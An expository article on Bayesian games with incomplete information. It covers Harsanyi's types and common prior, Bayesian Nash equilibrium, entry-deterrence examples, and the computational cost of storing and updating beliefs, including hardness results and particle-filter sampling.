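# Bayesian games with incomplete information: what it costs to keep beliefs about other players

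## The model: types, priors and best responses

A Bayesian game is a mathematical model of a situation in which several parties must act without knowing everything relevant about one another. Bidders at an auction do not know what the painting is worth to the other bidders. A company setting its price does not know its rival's costs, and a government negotiating arms control does not know how many missiles the other side has or how badly it wants a treaty. In game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, such a situation has incomplete information, meaning that some player does not know another player's payoffs (the numbers that measure how much a player wants each outcome), abilities or information.

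Each player in a Bayesian game assigns probabilities to what the others might be like, revises them by Bayes's rule when evidence comes in, and picks the action that does best on average. The Hungarian-born economist John Harsanyi worked out the model in three papers of 1967 and 1968. According to the Nobel Prize organisation's page *John C. Harsanyi*, this work gave the economics of information its theoretical foundation, and he shared the 1994 economics prize. Because of how the model is defined, keeping probabilities about other players takes very little work in a market with two firms but can become unmanageable with twenty.

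### An endless regress and a lottery

In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) thought game theory had a major failing because it dealt almost entirely with complete information, where everyone knows the rules and everyone's payoffs. He blamed this neglect on an infinite regress.

When two firms do not know each other's costs, firm 1's best price depends on what firm 2 will charge, which depends on firm 2's payoffs. Firm 1 therefore needs a probability distribution over the payoffs firm 2 might have. But firm 2's price also depends on what it believes about firm 1, so firm 1 needs a distribution over those beliefs too. Since firm 2 reasons in the same way, firm 1 also needs a distribution over what firm 2 believes about firm 1's beliefs, and so on without end. The number of expectations grows with the number of players. With six players,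 the first two levels alone require each player to hold five expectations about the others' payoffs and 25 about the others' expectations. The mathematician Robert Aumann had shown how to define these nested distributions properly, but Harsanyi objected that the resulting models would still be hopelessly cumbersome to use.

Harsanyi avoided the regress by adding an imaginary move at the start of the game, in which chance draws a type for each player. A type is everything private to a player that bears on the game, namely their payoffs, observations and beliefs. All the players know the probabilities of the draw, but each sees only their own type. For the two firms, he used four random events. Two of them determine each firm's costs and financial resources, and the other two determine how much each firm has found out about its rival. Firm 1 sees its own costs and findings, and both firms know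 the joint distribution of all four events.

Firm 1 no longer needs to assume anything about firm 2's beliefs, because it can calculate them. For each thing firm 2 might have learned, firm 1 can work out how likely firm 2 is to have learned it and what firm 2 would then believe. Firm 1 can calculate beliefs about beliefs, and every further level, in the same way, so one distribution replaces the endless list.

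The draw need not have really taken place. Two oil companies, for example, do not get their costs from a lottery. Harsanyi justified modelling them as if they did by arguing that a player who maximises expected payoff uses a personal probability of 0.4 exactly as they would use a known frequency of 0.4, so replacing one with the other changes no decision. He also interpreted the lottery from the viewpoint of an outside observer who knows only what the players know in common. To that observer, each player looks like a random pick from a population of possible players who differ in their costs and in how well informed they are. Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, separates "genuine" incomplete information of this sort from cases where a real chance move happened and the players saw different parts of it. Both use the same mathematics but need different interpretations.

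A real chance move of that kind, such as a deal of cards, produces imperfect information, which is easily confused with incomplete information. Ohio State University's *Bayesian Games* follows the traditional usage, in which information is incomplete when players are uncertain about payoffs and imperfect when they are uncertain about earlier moves. Poker has complete but imperfect information, because players know what a pot is worth and which hand beats which but cannot see each other's cards. Harsanyi's lottery turns incomplete information into imperfect information by treating a rival's unknown costs as the result of a chance move that the player did not see. Methods for analysing card games then apply to price wars too.

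Uncertainty about which moves a player has can be modelled as uncertainty about payoffs. Suppose a general does not know how many guns the enemy has. Harsanyi handled such cases by giving every player every move that anyone thinks possible, and attaching to the moves a player really lacks a payoff so bad that the player would never choose them. The general's uncertainty about whether the enemy can fire a thousand guns then becomes uncertainty about whether firing them would be a disaster for the enemy.

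The construction works only if the players' separate beliefs all come from one distribution, by conditioning on what each player has seen. Suppose two firms have no private information, and one thinks strong demand is 70% likely while the other thinks it is 20% likely. No single distribution produces both numbers, so the lottery cannot represent the situation. Harsanyi called beliefs that meet the condition consistent, and showed in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* (1968) that the distribution behind them is essentially unique. Game theorists now call that distribution the common prior, and they still argue over whether real players have one.

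### The game written out

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives the usual modern definition for finite games. A Bayesian game consists of:

- a set of players, numbered 1 to n;
- for each player i, a finite set Tᵢ of types the player could have;
- for each player i, a set Aᵢ of actions;
- a common prior p, which gives a probability p(t₁, …, tₙ) to every combination of types;
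- for each player i, a payoff uᵢ(a, t), which may depend on everyone's actions a and everyone's types t.

Everyone knows this list, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Only the player's own type is private. Textbooks define the model in different ways. Manea, in *Bayesian Games*, separates unknown facts about the world, such as the size of an oil field, from the types, and treats the common prior as an extra condition that a game may not satisfy. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Bayesian Games*, start from states of the world and give each player a signal about the state, which is the player's type. Facts that no player knows make little difference in any version, since the players can average over them before the game begins.

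Once player i has seen its own type tᵢ, it forms a belief about the types of everyone else, which the notation writes as t₋ᵢ. Bayes's rule gives the belief:

p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) = p(tᵢ, t₋ᵢ) / Σ p(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ), with the sum running over every combination s₋ᵢ of the others' types.

Player i's belief that the others have types t₋ᵢ is the prior probability of t₋ᵢ together with i's actual type, divided by the total prior probability of all combinations in which i has that type. A player's own type can therefore be evidence about the other players' types. Suppose two firms each have high or low costs, and the prior gives 0.4 to both high, 0.4 to both low, and 0.1 to each mixed case. A firm with high costs believes that its rival's costs are high with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If the prior instead gave 0.25 to each of the four cases, the firm's own costs would not be evidence about its rival's, and the probability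 would be 0.5.

A strategy for player i is a rule sᵢ that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every type in Tᵢ. Osborne and Rubinstein explain why the strategy must cover every type even though the player knows its own. Opponents do not know which type they face, so their best action depends on what each possible type would do, and the player's own best action depends on what they do. The actions assigned to types the player does not have describe what others expect those types to do.

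Given the others' strategies s₋ᵢ, type tᵢ can work out the expected payoff of any action aᵢ:

Uᵢ(aᵢ | tᵢ) = Σ p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) × uᵢ(aᵢ, s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ); tᵢ, t₋ᵢ), with the sum running over the others' types.

Each term is the payoff when the opponents have one combination of types and follow their strategies, weighted by the probability of that combination. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that for every player i and every type tᵢ, the action sᵢ(tᵢ) has an expected payoff at least as high as any other action in Aᵢ, given that type's beliefs and the other players' strategies. If each player has only one type, this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium. Harsanyi (1968), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II*, proved that the Bayesian Nash equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the game with the lottery added.

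Reinhard Selten privately suggested to Harsanyi another way to reach the same equilibria, which treats every type as a separate player and lets the lottery decide which of them take part. Six players with ten types each become 60 players, each choosing one action. Alternatively, each of the six players can choose a complete plan before learning its type. With two actions and ten types, each player has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible plans. Manea shows that the two methods give the same equilibria when every type has positive probability. When types form a continuum (every cost between 10 and 20, say), any single type has probability zero, so choosing plans in advance allows spurious equilibria in which a few types choose poor actions without lowering the plan's average payoff. For this reason he prefers to define equilibrium type by type.

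Manea gives a theorem that an equilibrium exists in games with finitely many types, where each player chooses from a compact and convex set (closed, bounded, and without gaps or dents) and payoffs are continuous, and concave in the player's own choice. Games with a finite list of actions meet these conditions if players may randomise, because the probabilities over a finite list form such a set and expected payoffs are linear in them. So every finite Bayesian game has at least one equilibrium, though finding one is often hard.

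### A firm deciding whether to enter

In a standard example, a firm considers entering a market that another company already occupies. The incumbent may be tough, with costs so low that it would rather fight a price war than share the market, or soft, in which case it would share. The firm assigns probability 0.4 to the incumbent being tough. The firm's payoff from entering is −2 against a tough incumbent and +1 against a soft one, and its payoff from staying out is 0.

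If the firm believes the incumbent is tough with probability q, its expected payoff from entering is −2q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 − 3q, which is positive only if q is below 1/3. Under the prior, q is 0.4 and the expected payoff is −0.2, so the firm stays out even though the incumbent is more likely to be soft than tough. In equilibrium, a tough incumbent would fight an entrant, a soft one would share, and the firm stays out.

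Suppose the firm can observe the incumbent before deciding. A small competitor opens in a neighbouring town, and the incumbent may or may not cut its prices there. Tough incumbents cut with probability 0.9 and soft ones with probability 0.3. These two numbers form the likelihood model that Bayes's rule requires, which gives the probability that each type would do what the firm observed. The firm multiplies each prior probability by the matching likelihood, then divides each product by the sum of the products.

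| | Before watching | Incumbent cuts | Incumbent does not cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tough | 0.40 | 0.40 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.04 |
| Soft | 0.60 | 0.60 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.60 × 0.7 = 0.42 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Probability of tough | 0.40 | 0.36/0.54 ≈ 0.67 | 0.04/0.46 ≈ 0.09 |
| Value of entering | −0.2 | −1 | about +0.74 |

If the firm sees a price cut, it stays out, as it would have done anyway. If it sees no cut, which happens 46% of the time, it enters and expects about 0.74. A firm that can watch therefore expects 0.46 × 0.74 = 0.34. A firm that cannot watch stays out and gets 0, so the observation is worth 0.34. The last column of the table gives the same figure, as 0.42 × 1 from entering against soft incumbents less 0.04 × 2 from entering against tough ones. Knowing the incumbent's type for certain would be worth 0.6, so one imperfect observation of its pricing is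 worth a little over half as much.

An observation has value only if it can change what the firm does. If the prior probability of "tough" had been below 1/7, the firm would enter even after seeing a price cut. If it had been above 7/9, the firm would stay out even after seeing no price cut. In either case the observation has no value, however much it changes the firm's belief.

The likelihoods may also be unreliable, because the incumbent chooses whether to cut. The story draws heavily on two papers that address this point. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, started from Selten's model of a chain store that faces challengers in one town after another. If everyone knows the store's payoffs, it never gains by building a reputation for toughness, but they showed that reputation matters once there is a small amount of uncertainty about those payoffs. Milgrom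 and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, similarly argued that a firm may rationally lose money fighting early entrants because doing so scares off later ones. A soft incumbent that knows it is being watched therefore has a motive to cut prices more than 30% of the time. If soft incumbents cut with probability r, the observation is worth 0.6 × (1 − r) − 0.08 to the firm, and once r passes about 0.87 it is worth nothing.

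When the incumbent's behaviour is fixed, the firm is solving a decision problem. Equilibrium matters more when both sides have to adjust. Garrido-Merchán gives an example with the uncertainty reversed, where the incumbent does not know whether the entrant is strong or weak.

| | Incumbent fights | Incumbent makes room |
|---|---|---|
| Strong entrant | entrant 1, incumbent −1 | entrant 3, incumbent 1 |
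| Weak entrant | entrant −2, incumbent 2 | entrant 2, incumbent 1 |

An entrant that stays out gets 0 and leaves the incumbent with 4. Strong entrants enter whatever the incumbent does, and weak ones enter only if they expect it to accommodate them. When 60% of entrants are strong, the incumbent's expected payoff is 0.2 if it fights every entrant and 1 if it accommodates them, so it accommodates and both types enter. Weak entrants avoid a fight because the incumbent can't tell them from strong ones.

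That equilibrium breaks down if fewer than a third of potential entrants are strong. If they all entered, the incumbent would fight, so the weak would stay out. The incumbent would then face only strong entrants and make room for them, so the weak would come back. No set of definite actions is stable, so the players have to randomise. When 20% of potential entrants are strong, half of the weak ones enter in equilibrium and the incumbent fights half the time. Exactly a third of those who enter are then strong, which is the only belief that leaves the incumbent indifferent between fighting and not. The belief and the strategies depend on each other, so a player must work out both together.

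Strategic adjustment also means that a player can lose by having more information, whereas someone deciding alone never does, since they can always ignore it. Osborne and Rubinstein ask their students to construct a game in which a player earns more by not knowing the other player's type, and a coin toss is enough to produce the effect. Player 1 chooses between a safe action, which always pays 1, and a bold one, which pays 2 if player 2 cooperates and 0 otherwise. Against the bold action, player 2 can cooperate and get 2, or guess how the coin fell and get 3 if right and 0 if wrong. Against the safe action, all of player 2's payoffs are a tenth as large. If neither player has seen the coin, player 2 cooperates, because 2 beats an average of 1.5. Player 1 foresees this and plays bold, and both get 2. Now suppose player 2 sees the coin and player 1 knows this. Player 2 will guess, because guessing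 now pays 3. Player 1 foresees that too and plays safe, so player 2 gets 0.3 instead of 2.

### Five costs, and the first to grow

The entering firm only had to store one number, revise it with a few multiplications, and compare the result with 1/3. In bigger games, a player has five separate burdens. It must store its beliefs, update them whenever somebody acts, and solve for a strategy, which means working out what every type of every opponent will do. It may also have to exchange messages with other players to learn what they know. All of this takes time, and the delay can itself reduce the player's payoff. If waiting to see the incumbent's prices cut the firm's gain against a soft incumbent from 1 to 0.5, the observation would be worth 0.13 instead of 0.34.

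Storage is the easiest requirement to count. Suppose a player faces five opponents, each with ten possible types. If the types are independent, the player keeps a separate list of ten probabilities for each opponent, 50 numbers in all. (45 would be enough, since each list adds up to 1.) If the types are correlated, the player needs a probability for every combination of the five types, or 10⁵ = 100,000 numbers. Adding a sixth opponent raises the total to 60 in the independent case and a million in the correlated case. In general, m opponents with k types each require m × k numbers if their types are independent and kᵐ if they are correlated.

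Players' types are normally correlated. Harsanyi noted that the common prior does not in general split into one independent distribution per player. Five airlines buy the same fuel, for example, and five bidders for an oil field have drilled into the same rock. A player can save memory by assuming independence and keeping a separate list of probabilities for each other player, but then learning that four airlines are in trouble over fuel does not change the probability that the fifth is.

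A player can often record the correlation between types with fewer numbers. Suppose the five types are correlated only because all of them depend on the price of fuel, which may be low, middling or high. The player can then store three probabilities for the fuel price and, for each price, five lists of ten probabilities, one for each type. These 153 numbers hold the same information as the 100,000 joint probabilities.

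## Updating a belief from what another player does

Storing 153 numbers instead of 100,000 helps a player only if the player can also revise them with little computation whenever an airline acts. Every revision applies Bayes's rule. In some games this takes one multiplication per type, and in others the work grows exponentially with the number of players or the length of the game.

### One update, step by step

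Suppose a player sees another player take action a. Let p(t) be the probability that the player gave to each type t beforehand, and s(a | t) the likelihood of action a under type t. The player revises each probability just as the entering firm did after watching the incumbent:

p(t | a) = p(t) × s(a | t) / Σ p(t′) × s(a | t′), with the sum running over every type t′.

The sum is the probability that the player gave to a before seeing it.

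The new probabilities become the prior for the next action. Albrecht (2015), in *Utilising Policy Types for Effective Ad Hoc Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, used this rule to design programs that can work with partners they have never met. He computes the likelihood of a whole history under a type by multiplying the probabilities that the type would have taken each action, given everything that had happened before it.

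With only two types, odds are easier to follow than probabilities. The firm considering entry starts with odds of 2 to 3 that the incumbent is tough (0.4 against 0.6). Tough incumbents cut prices in a neighbouring town three times as often as soft ones, so each cut triples the odds. They leave prices alone a seventh as often, so each town without a cut divides the odds by seven. If the firm watches two towns and sees one cut, the odds are 2/3 × 3 ÷ 7 = 2/7, a probability of 0.22, and the firm enters. After two cuts the odds are 6 to 1 and it stays out. The order of the observations doesn't matter. The firm can forget them and keep only the odds, provided the incumbent's pricing in one town does not depend on what it did in another.

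Because the update multiplies action probabilities, a type that would never have taken the observed action drops to probability zero and stays there, whatever the later evidence. This is correct if each player keeps one type throughout the game. It fails for a person who switches between two simple rules, since their actions will sooner or later contradict both and reduce both to zero. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, therefore also analysed a version that adds the action probabilities, so that a single unexpected action lowers a type's probability without reducing it to zero.

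### The likelihoods are the other player's strategy

The numbers 0.9 and 0.3 in the entry example are values of s(a | t), the probability that type t takes action a. The incumbent chooses them as its strategy, so the firm cannot look them up as it could the error rates of a medical test. If the incumbent chose different probabilities, the same price cut would be different evidence about its type.

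Suppose soft incumbents learn to cut prices more often, while tough ones go on cutting with probability 0.9:

| Soft incumbents cut with probability | Chance that the firm sees no cut | Probability of tough after no cut | Value of watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0 |

At 0.8 the firm still enters when it sees no cut, but it rarely sees that, so the observation loses almost nine tenths of its value. At 0.95 the rare incumbent that does not cut is more likely to be tough than soft, so the firm should stay out whatever it sees. A firm still using the old figure of 0.3 would put the probability of tough at 0.09 after seeing no cut, enter, and do 0.05 worse on average than a firm that never looked.

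To find out which row applies, the firm has to work out what soft incumbents will choose to do. Suppose a price cut costs a soft incumbent 1 and the firm's entry costs it 2. If soft incumbents cut less than about 87% of the time, the firm enters whenever it sees no cut, so every soft incumbent would do better to cut. If they cut more often than that, the firm never enters, so none of them has a reason to cut. The only equilibrium is for soft incumbents to cut 13/15 of the time, or about 87%. A firm that sees no cut then believes the incumbent is tough with probability 1/3 and is indifferent between entering and staying out. It must enter half the time after seeing no cut, so that a soft incumbent's expected loss from not cutting, 0.5 × 2, equals the cost of a cut. In this equilibrium, seeing whether the incumbent cuts is worth nothing to the firm, because it would do equally well by never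 entering.

The same action can raise or lower a belief, depending on the player's strategy. Gal and Pfeffer (2008), in *Networks of Influence Diagrams*, analysed a baseball game in which one manager, Alice, decides whether to have a runner steal a base, and the other, Bob, decides whether to call a pitch that makes stealing riskier. Leaving out ties, their figures give Alice's team a 57% chance of being ahead. If Alice has a fixed habit of stealing with probability 0.75 when ahead and 0.65 when not, a listener who hears about a steal but not the score should raise that chance to 61%. In the game's equilibrium, Alice steals with probability 0.2 when ahead and 0.8 when behind, so the listener should lower it to 25%.

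In games with many moves, a belief depends by definition on the players' strategies. *History Filtering in Imperfect Information Games* (Solinas, Rebstock and colleagues, 2023) uses histories, which are complete records of a game's positions and moves, including the hidden ones. The reach probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of all its chance events and player actions. A player's belief in a history is its reach probability divided by the total for all the histories that the player cannot tell apart. The player's own action probabilities are the same in every one of those histories, so they cancel, but the other players' action probabilities remain.

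A player can escape this circle either by solving for beliefs and strategies at once, which means finding an equilibrium, or by fixing the likelihoods in advance. Albrecht and colleagues define a type as a complete behaviour, in effect a program that takes the history so far and returns a probability for each action. An expert writes a list of these programs, or a computer extracts them from records of past play, and the player compares their predictions with what the other player does. This makes beliefs easy to compute, but the player's predictions may be wrong if no program on the list behaves like the real opponent.

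### What makes an update cheap

When the likelihoods are known, five opponents with ten types each cost only 50 multiplications per round, as long as three conditions hold. The types must be independent under the prior, everybody must see every action, and each player's action must depend only on its own type and on events that everyone saw. For two opponents who take actions a₁ and a₂, the player can then regroup the product of priors and likelihoods:

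p(t₁) p(t₂) × s₁(a₁ | t₁) s₂(a₂ | t₂) = [p(t₁) s₁(a₁ | t₁)] × [p(t₂) s₂(a₂ | t₂)]

Each bracket concerns one opponent, so the player can update the two lists separately. The types remain independent after the update, so updating in the next round takes just as little computation.

The regrouping fails when types are correlated. With no further structure, the player must multiply each of the 100,000 joint probabilities by a likelihood every time an airline acts. Update time therefore grows in the same way as storage, as *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types* (2019) confirms for a program that tracks other players. In one of the paper's examples, each player's behaviour identifies its type perfectly, but a program that keeps separate lists still ends up giving each of the four combinations of types a probability of 0.25, which is wrong because the types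 are correlated.

Because the airlines all depend on fuel, the player can update beliefs with less computation. If one airline drops a route, the player takes each of the three fuel prices in turn, multiplies that airline's ten type probabilities by the likelihoods, and adds up the results. This gives the probability of dropping a route at each price. Suppose these probabilities are 0.1 when fuel is cheap, 0.2 when it is moderately priced and 0.6 when it is expensive, and the prior probabilities of the three prices are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Three more multiplications and a division raise the probability of expensive fuel from 0.3 to 0.62. If a second airline drops a route too, the probability rises to 0.85. The lists for the other airlines do not change, because they already depend on the fuel price, but the player now puts most weight on the lists for expensive fuel and so expects trouble at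 all of those airlines. Each update takes 33 multiplications, compared with 100,000 for the full table.

A player's type grows whenever the player learns something that others do not see. If an incumbent receives a confidential market report each month, and each report is good or bad, then after a year there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible records for each type it could have started with.

In long games, hidden moves can also enlarge the set of positions a player has to consider. In two-player Texas hold'em poker, only the deal is hidden. A player who sees their own two cards has to consider 1,225 hands for the opponent, and an onlooker who sees neither hand has to consider about 1.6 million pairs of hands. Neither number grows during the game. Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, contrast this with Fog of War chess,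 where each player sees only part of the board. The set of positions that a player cannot tell apart often reaches a million and can reach a billion, and it can grow from hundreds to millions and shrink back within a few moves.

### Proofs that updating can be hard

The fuel-price model is a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities joined by arrows, where each quantity has a table of probabilities that depend only on the quantities with arrows pointing to it. Fuel has an arrow to each airline's type, and each type has an arrow to that airline's actions. Networks can describe very large joint distributions in little space, but updating in them is not always quick.

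Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would also solve thousands of other problems quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that the proof works because a network can encode a logical puzzle. For example, an opponent in a game might have 50 private yes-or-no facts and take a certain action only if the facts meet a long list of conditions. A player who sees the action has to work out which of the 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion, meet the conditions. Even deciding whether the action was possible means solving the puzzle.

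Cooper's result is about the worst case and assumes that the network may have any shape and that any of its quantities may be observed, according to *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks*. Kwisthout, in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, reports that exact inference is tractable when each quantity has few values and the network has low tree-width, a rough measure of how many quantities a calculation must consider together. The fuel example easily meets these conditions because the airlines share only one influence. If they shared 20 separate yes-or-no influences, the player might have to consider about a million (2²⁰) combinations instead of three fuel prices.

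Approximating an updated belief is NP-hard too, as Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993. Kwisthout notes that their result holds for any guaranteed error below 0.5, even with only one observed quantity and at most three arrows into any quantity. Always answering "50%" is never wrong by more than 0.5, so in the worst case no fast method can guarantee a smaller error than a player who ignores the evidence. Huggins adds that this limit also applies to randomised methods, which may fail occasionally, unless they can solve NP-hard problems quickly.

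Dagum and Luby later found an important exception. Their 1997 paper, *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, pointed out that the hardness result holds for networks that may contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. The exception depends on the ratio between the highest and lowest probability that the table gives each value of each quantity. A price cut has probability 0.9 or 0.3, a ratio of 3, and no cut has probability 0.7 or 0.1, a ratio of 7. If all such ratios are modest, a sampling method approximates the answer in reasonable time. According to Kwisthout, the number of observed quantities must also be small, because with unlimited observations the problem is NP-hard again even when the ratios are close to 1. The exception therefore suits games in which every type randomises and the player has seen only a few actions. It does not apply where each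 type always does the same thing, because the tables are then full of zeros.

These results all assume that the player has the network and wants probabilities from it. In a game with hidden moves, the player may not know which histories are possible. Solinas and colleagues studied this problem for games with finitely many positions and actions, where a computer can quickly evaluate the rules and everyone's strategy. They constructed a game in which player 1 secretly sets some yes-or-no switches, and each turn a random true statement about three of the switches becomes public. To find even one setting that fits all the statements, player 2 has to solve a satisfiability problem, a standard hard problem of logic. So finding a single consistent history is intractable in the worst case, and finding all of them, or sampling them with the right probabilities, is at least as hard.

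They also proved that listing all the histories takes polynomial time if and only if the number of histories that fit the public record grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the game. Poker meets this condition when each player holds two cards, however large the deck, but not when the number of cards in each hand also grows, because the number of deals then grows exponentially. Listing can be too slow in practice even when the condition is met. The card games Skat and Hearts have a fixed upper limit on the number of deals, yet Solinas and colleagues consider listing them infeasible on current hardware.

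People who watch each other's choices face a further difficulty, even if they are all honest. *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2017) models a group, such as a jury, trying to find out which of two things is true. Everyone has the same prior and receives one private signal. In each round, everyone announces which answer they think more likely, hears only some of the others, and updates. The first round is easy because each announcement reveals the speaker's signal, so a listener can add up the evidence from the people they hear. Updating is harder from the second round on, because those people are also taking account of announcements that the listener did not hear.

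Working out what to believe from other people's announcements can be NP-hard. The proof uses a group arranged in layers. Each person in the middle layer hears two people in the bottom layer and announces "yes" if at least one of them had a positive signal. The person at the top hears "yes" from everyone in the middle layer, so at least one member of every pair must have had a positive signal. Depending on how the pairs overlap, this could require nearly all the signals to be positive or as few as 85% of them. The top person should be close to certain in one direction in the first case and the other direction in the second. Telling the two cases apart is NP-hard, so even roughly estimating the belief is also NP-hard.

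The proof relies on specially designed networks and combinations of signals that almost never occur, and Hązła and colleagues do not suggest that ordinary committees look like this. Their general method eliminates impossible combinations of signals one by one. With two possible signals, it may take about four million times as long for a group of twenty people as for a group of ten. It becomes fast when you also listen to everyone who influences the people you listen to, because you can then keep a separate list of possible signals for each of them. A year later, in *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard*, Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2018) proved that the problem is PSPACE-hard. This puts it in a class believed to be harder still, along with working out who wins a game with many alternating moves. They mention one tractable variant, in which the signals follow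 a bell curve and people announce their exact beliefs instead of a yes or no.

### Fewer types and smaller tables

Since the hardness results concern the worst case, system builders look for models that keep the calculation small in the games they care about. Bayesian networks are one such model, but an ordinary network contains only chance events, and a game also contains decisions. Multi-agent influence diagrams add a node for each decision and each payoff, with arrows into a decision node showing what the player knows when making that decision. Gal and Pfeffer describe how, once somebody has worked out a strategy for a decision, its node becomes a chance node whose probability table is the strategy. The diagram is then an ordinary network, and a player can enter an observed action and read off the updated probabilities.

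Gal and Pfeffer's network of influence diagrams links several diagrams, each representing one way a player might think. In a version of the baseball game where experts have publicly advised Alice to steal, Bob believes with probability 0.7 that she will follow their advice and with probability 0.3 that she will work out her best response. Each possibility has its own diagram, and a special node in Bob's diagram records these probabilities. Converting a Bayesian game into such a network takes time proportional to the game's size, but converting a network into a Bayesian game may make it exponentially larger. Any reduction in size comes from structure in the game, so the network is no smaller when the game plays out differently for every combination of private facts.

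A player can also keep fewer probabilities by merging types that behave alike. If two types would take every action with the same probability in every situation, they get the same likelihood at each update, so the ratio of their probabilities never changes. The player can add their probabilities together and treat them as a single type, as long as the player's own payoff does not depend on which of the two it faces. For example, if an incumbent's behaviour depends only on how many of the year's confidential reports were good, 13 groups replace 4,096 possible records. If each of the five airlines has ten types but only three distinct ways of behaving, the 100,000 combinations become 3⁵ = 243. However, two types that behave alike under one set of strategies may behave differently when another player changes strategy, so a player who is still searching for an equilibrium may have to regroup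 at every step.

In practice designers often settle for a few crude types. At the Royal Society's 2012 summer exhibition in London, visitors played rock-paper-scissors or the prisoner's dilemma against Albrecht's program, which used five types for the first game and six for the second. Its average payoff matched that of the alternative algorithms he tried, and it did better on other measures, such as winning rate. These are very small games, but a few types were enough even though the visitors behaved in many different ways.

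### Sampling, and running out of samples

When there are too many types to list, a player can keep a random sample of them. The standard method is the particle filter, in which each particle is one complete guess at everything hidden. The player starts by drawing, for example, 1,000 particles from the prior. After an observation, the player weights each particle by the probability that its type would have produced the observation, then draws 1,000 new particles from the old ones in proportion to their weights. In the entry example, about 400 particles would be tough and 600 soft. After a price cut, the tough particles have a total weight of 400 × 0.9 = 360 and the soft ones 600 × 0.3 = 180, so about 667 of the new particles are tough, which is close to the exact answer of two thirds.

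If the true probability is P, an estimate from N independent particles has a typical error of √(P(1 − P)/N). For P = 2/3 that is about 0.047 with 100 particles and 0.0047 with 10,000, so one more decimal place takes a hundred times as many particles. The formula does not depend on the number of possible types, which is why sampling can work when there are too many types to list. Weighting the particles makes the error somewhat larger, and it can become much larger if a few particles carry nearly all the weight. Resampling prevents this by dropping particles that have become implausible and copying those that fit.

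But resampling only copies existing particles, so it cannot add a type that none of them has. Suppose the true type has a prior probability of 1 in 10,000. With 1,000 particles, there is a 90% chance that none has this type, in which case the particle filter will give it a probability of zero whatever the evidence. If each observation is three times as likely under the true type as under the others, exact updating would make the true type more likely than not after nine observations. A 95% chance of including it at the start takes about 30,000 particles. Even a particle with the right type can be lost by chance, since one of average weight has a 37% chance of not being copied in any given round of resampling.

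Small probabilities take many samples to estimate, even without resampling. Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, identified probabilities near zero as a particular problem for simulation methods. To estimate a probability of 1 in 10,000 to within a tenth of its value, a player needs about a million samples. Long histories make this worse, because any particular sequence of actions is unlikely. The simplest sampling method simulates the game at random and discards every run that does not match what happened, and Kwisthout notes that the number of runs it needs depends on how probable the evidence was. If an opponent has made ten moves, each with probability 0.2, only about one run in ten million matches.

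An alternative is to start from one history that fits the evidence and repeatedly make small changes to it. Solinas and colleagues developed a method of this kind for trick-taking card games such as bridge, where a player who fails to follow suit reveals that they have no cards in it. Finding one possible deal is easy in these games, because a standard network-flow algorithm can assign the unseen cards without giving any player a suit they lack. Suppose two players each hold three unseen cards, and the six cards are three spades, one heart and two diamonds. If the first player has no diamonds and the second has no hearts, only three of the 20 ways to deal the cards are possible.

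The program starts from that first deal and proposes small swaps of cards between players. It accepts or rejects each swap based on how probable the two deals are under the players' strategies, and over many swaps it visits each deal with the right frequency. Solinas and colleagues tested it on Oh Hell, a game in which players predict how many tricks they will win. In a version with 544,320 possible deals, the program needed only 8,000 swaps to give a good estimate of the average payoff. With a full 52-card deck, Oh Hell can have more than 10⁶¹ histories that fit what everyone has seen. They proved that the method is correct in the long run, provided every player gives some probability to every action, but did not prove how quickly it converges.

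## When the prior or the list of types is wrong

A player can apply Bayes's rule perfectly and still end up believing something false, because the rule only moves probability among the types the player started with. The player may have listed the right types but given them the wrong prior probabilities. The other player's true type may be missing from the list. Or the other player may have no fixed type, because they are also learning from the game and changing how they act. Evidence usually corrects a wrong prior. But if the other player's type is missing from the list or keeps changing, more evidence can make the player more certain of something false.

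### The right types with the wrong probabilities

Suppose the firm considering entry starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the incumbent is tough, but the incumbent is actually soft. Every town without a price cut multiplies the odds of soft by seven, and every town with a cut divides them by three. A soft incumbent leaves prices alone in seven towns out of ten, so the odds of soft typically grow by a factor of 2.8 per town. The odds are about even after seven towns and more than 1,000 to 1 in favour of soft after fourteen.

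A firm that must decide today cannot watch seven towns, so it has to rely on its prior. A bad prior can also do lasting damage in a long game, for example when an unforgiving opponent keeps punishing an early mistake after the player has corrected the belief behind it. Albrecht and colleagues tested the effect of priors with a program that played against several kinds of opponents, including decision trees and neural networks produced by simulated evolution. The program's choice of prior had a significant effect on its long-term payoffs. Planning further ahead reduced the effect in some cases and increased it in others.

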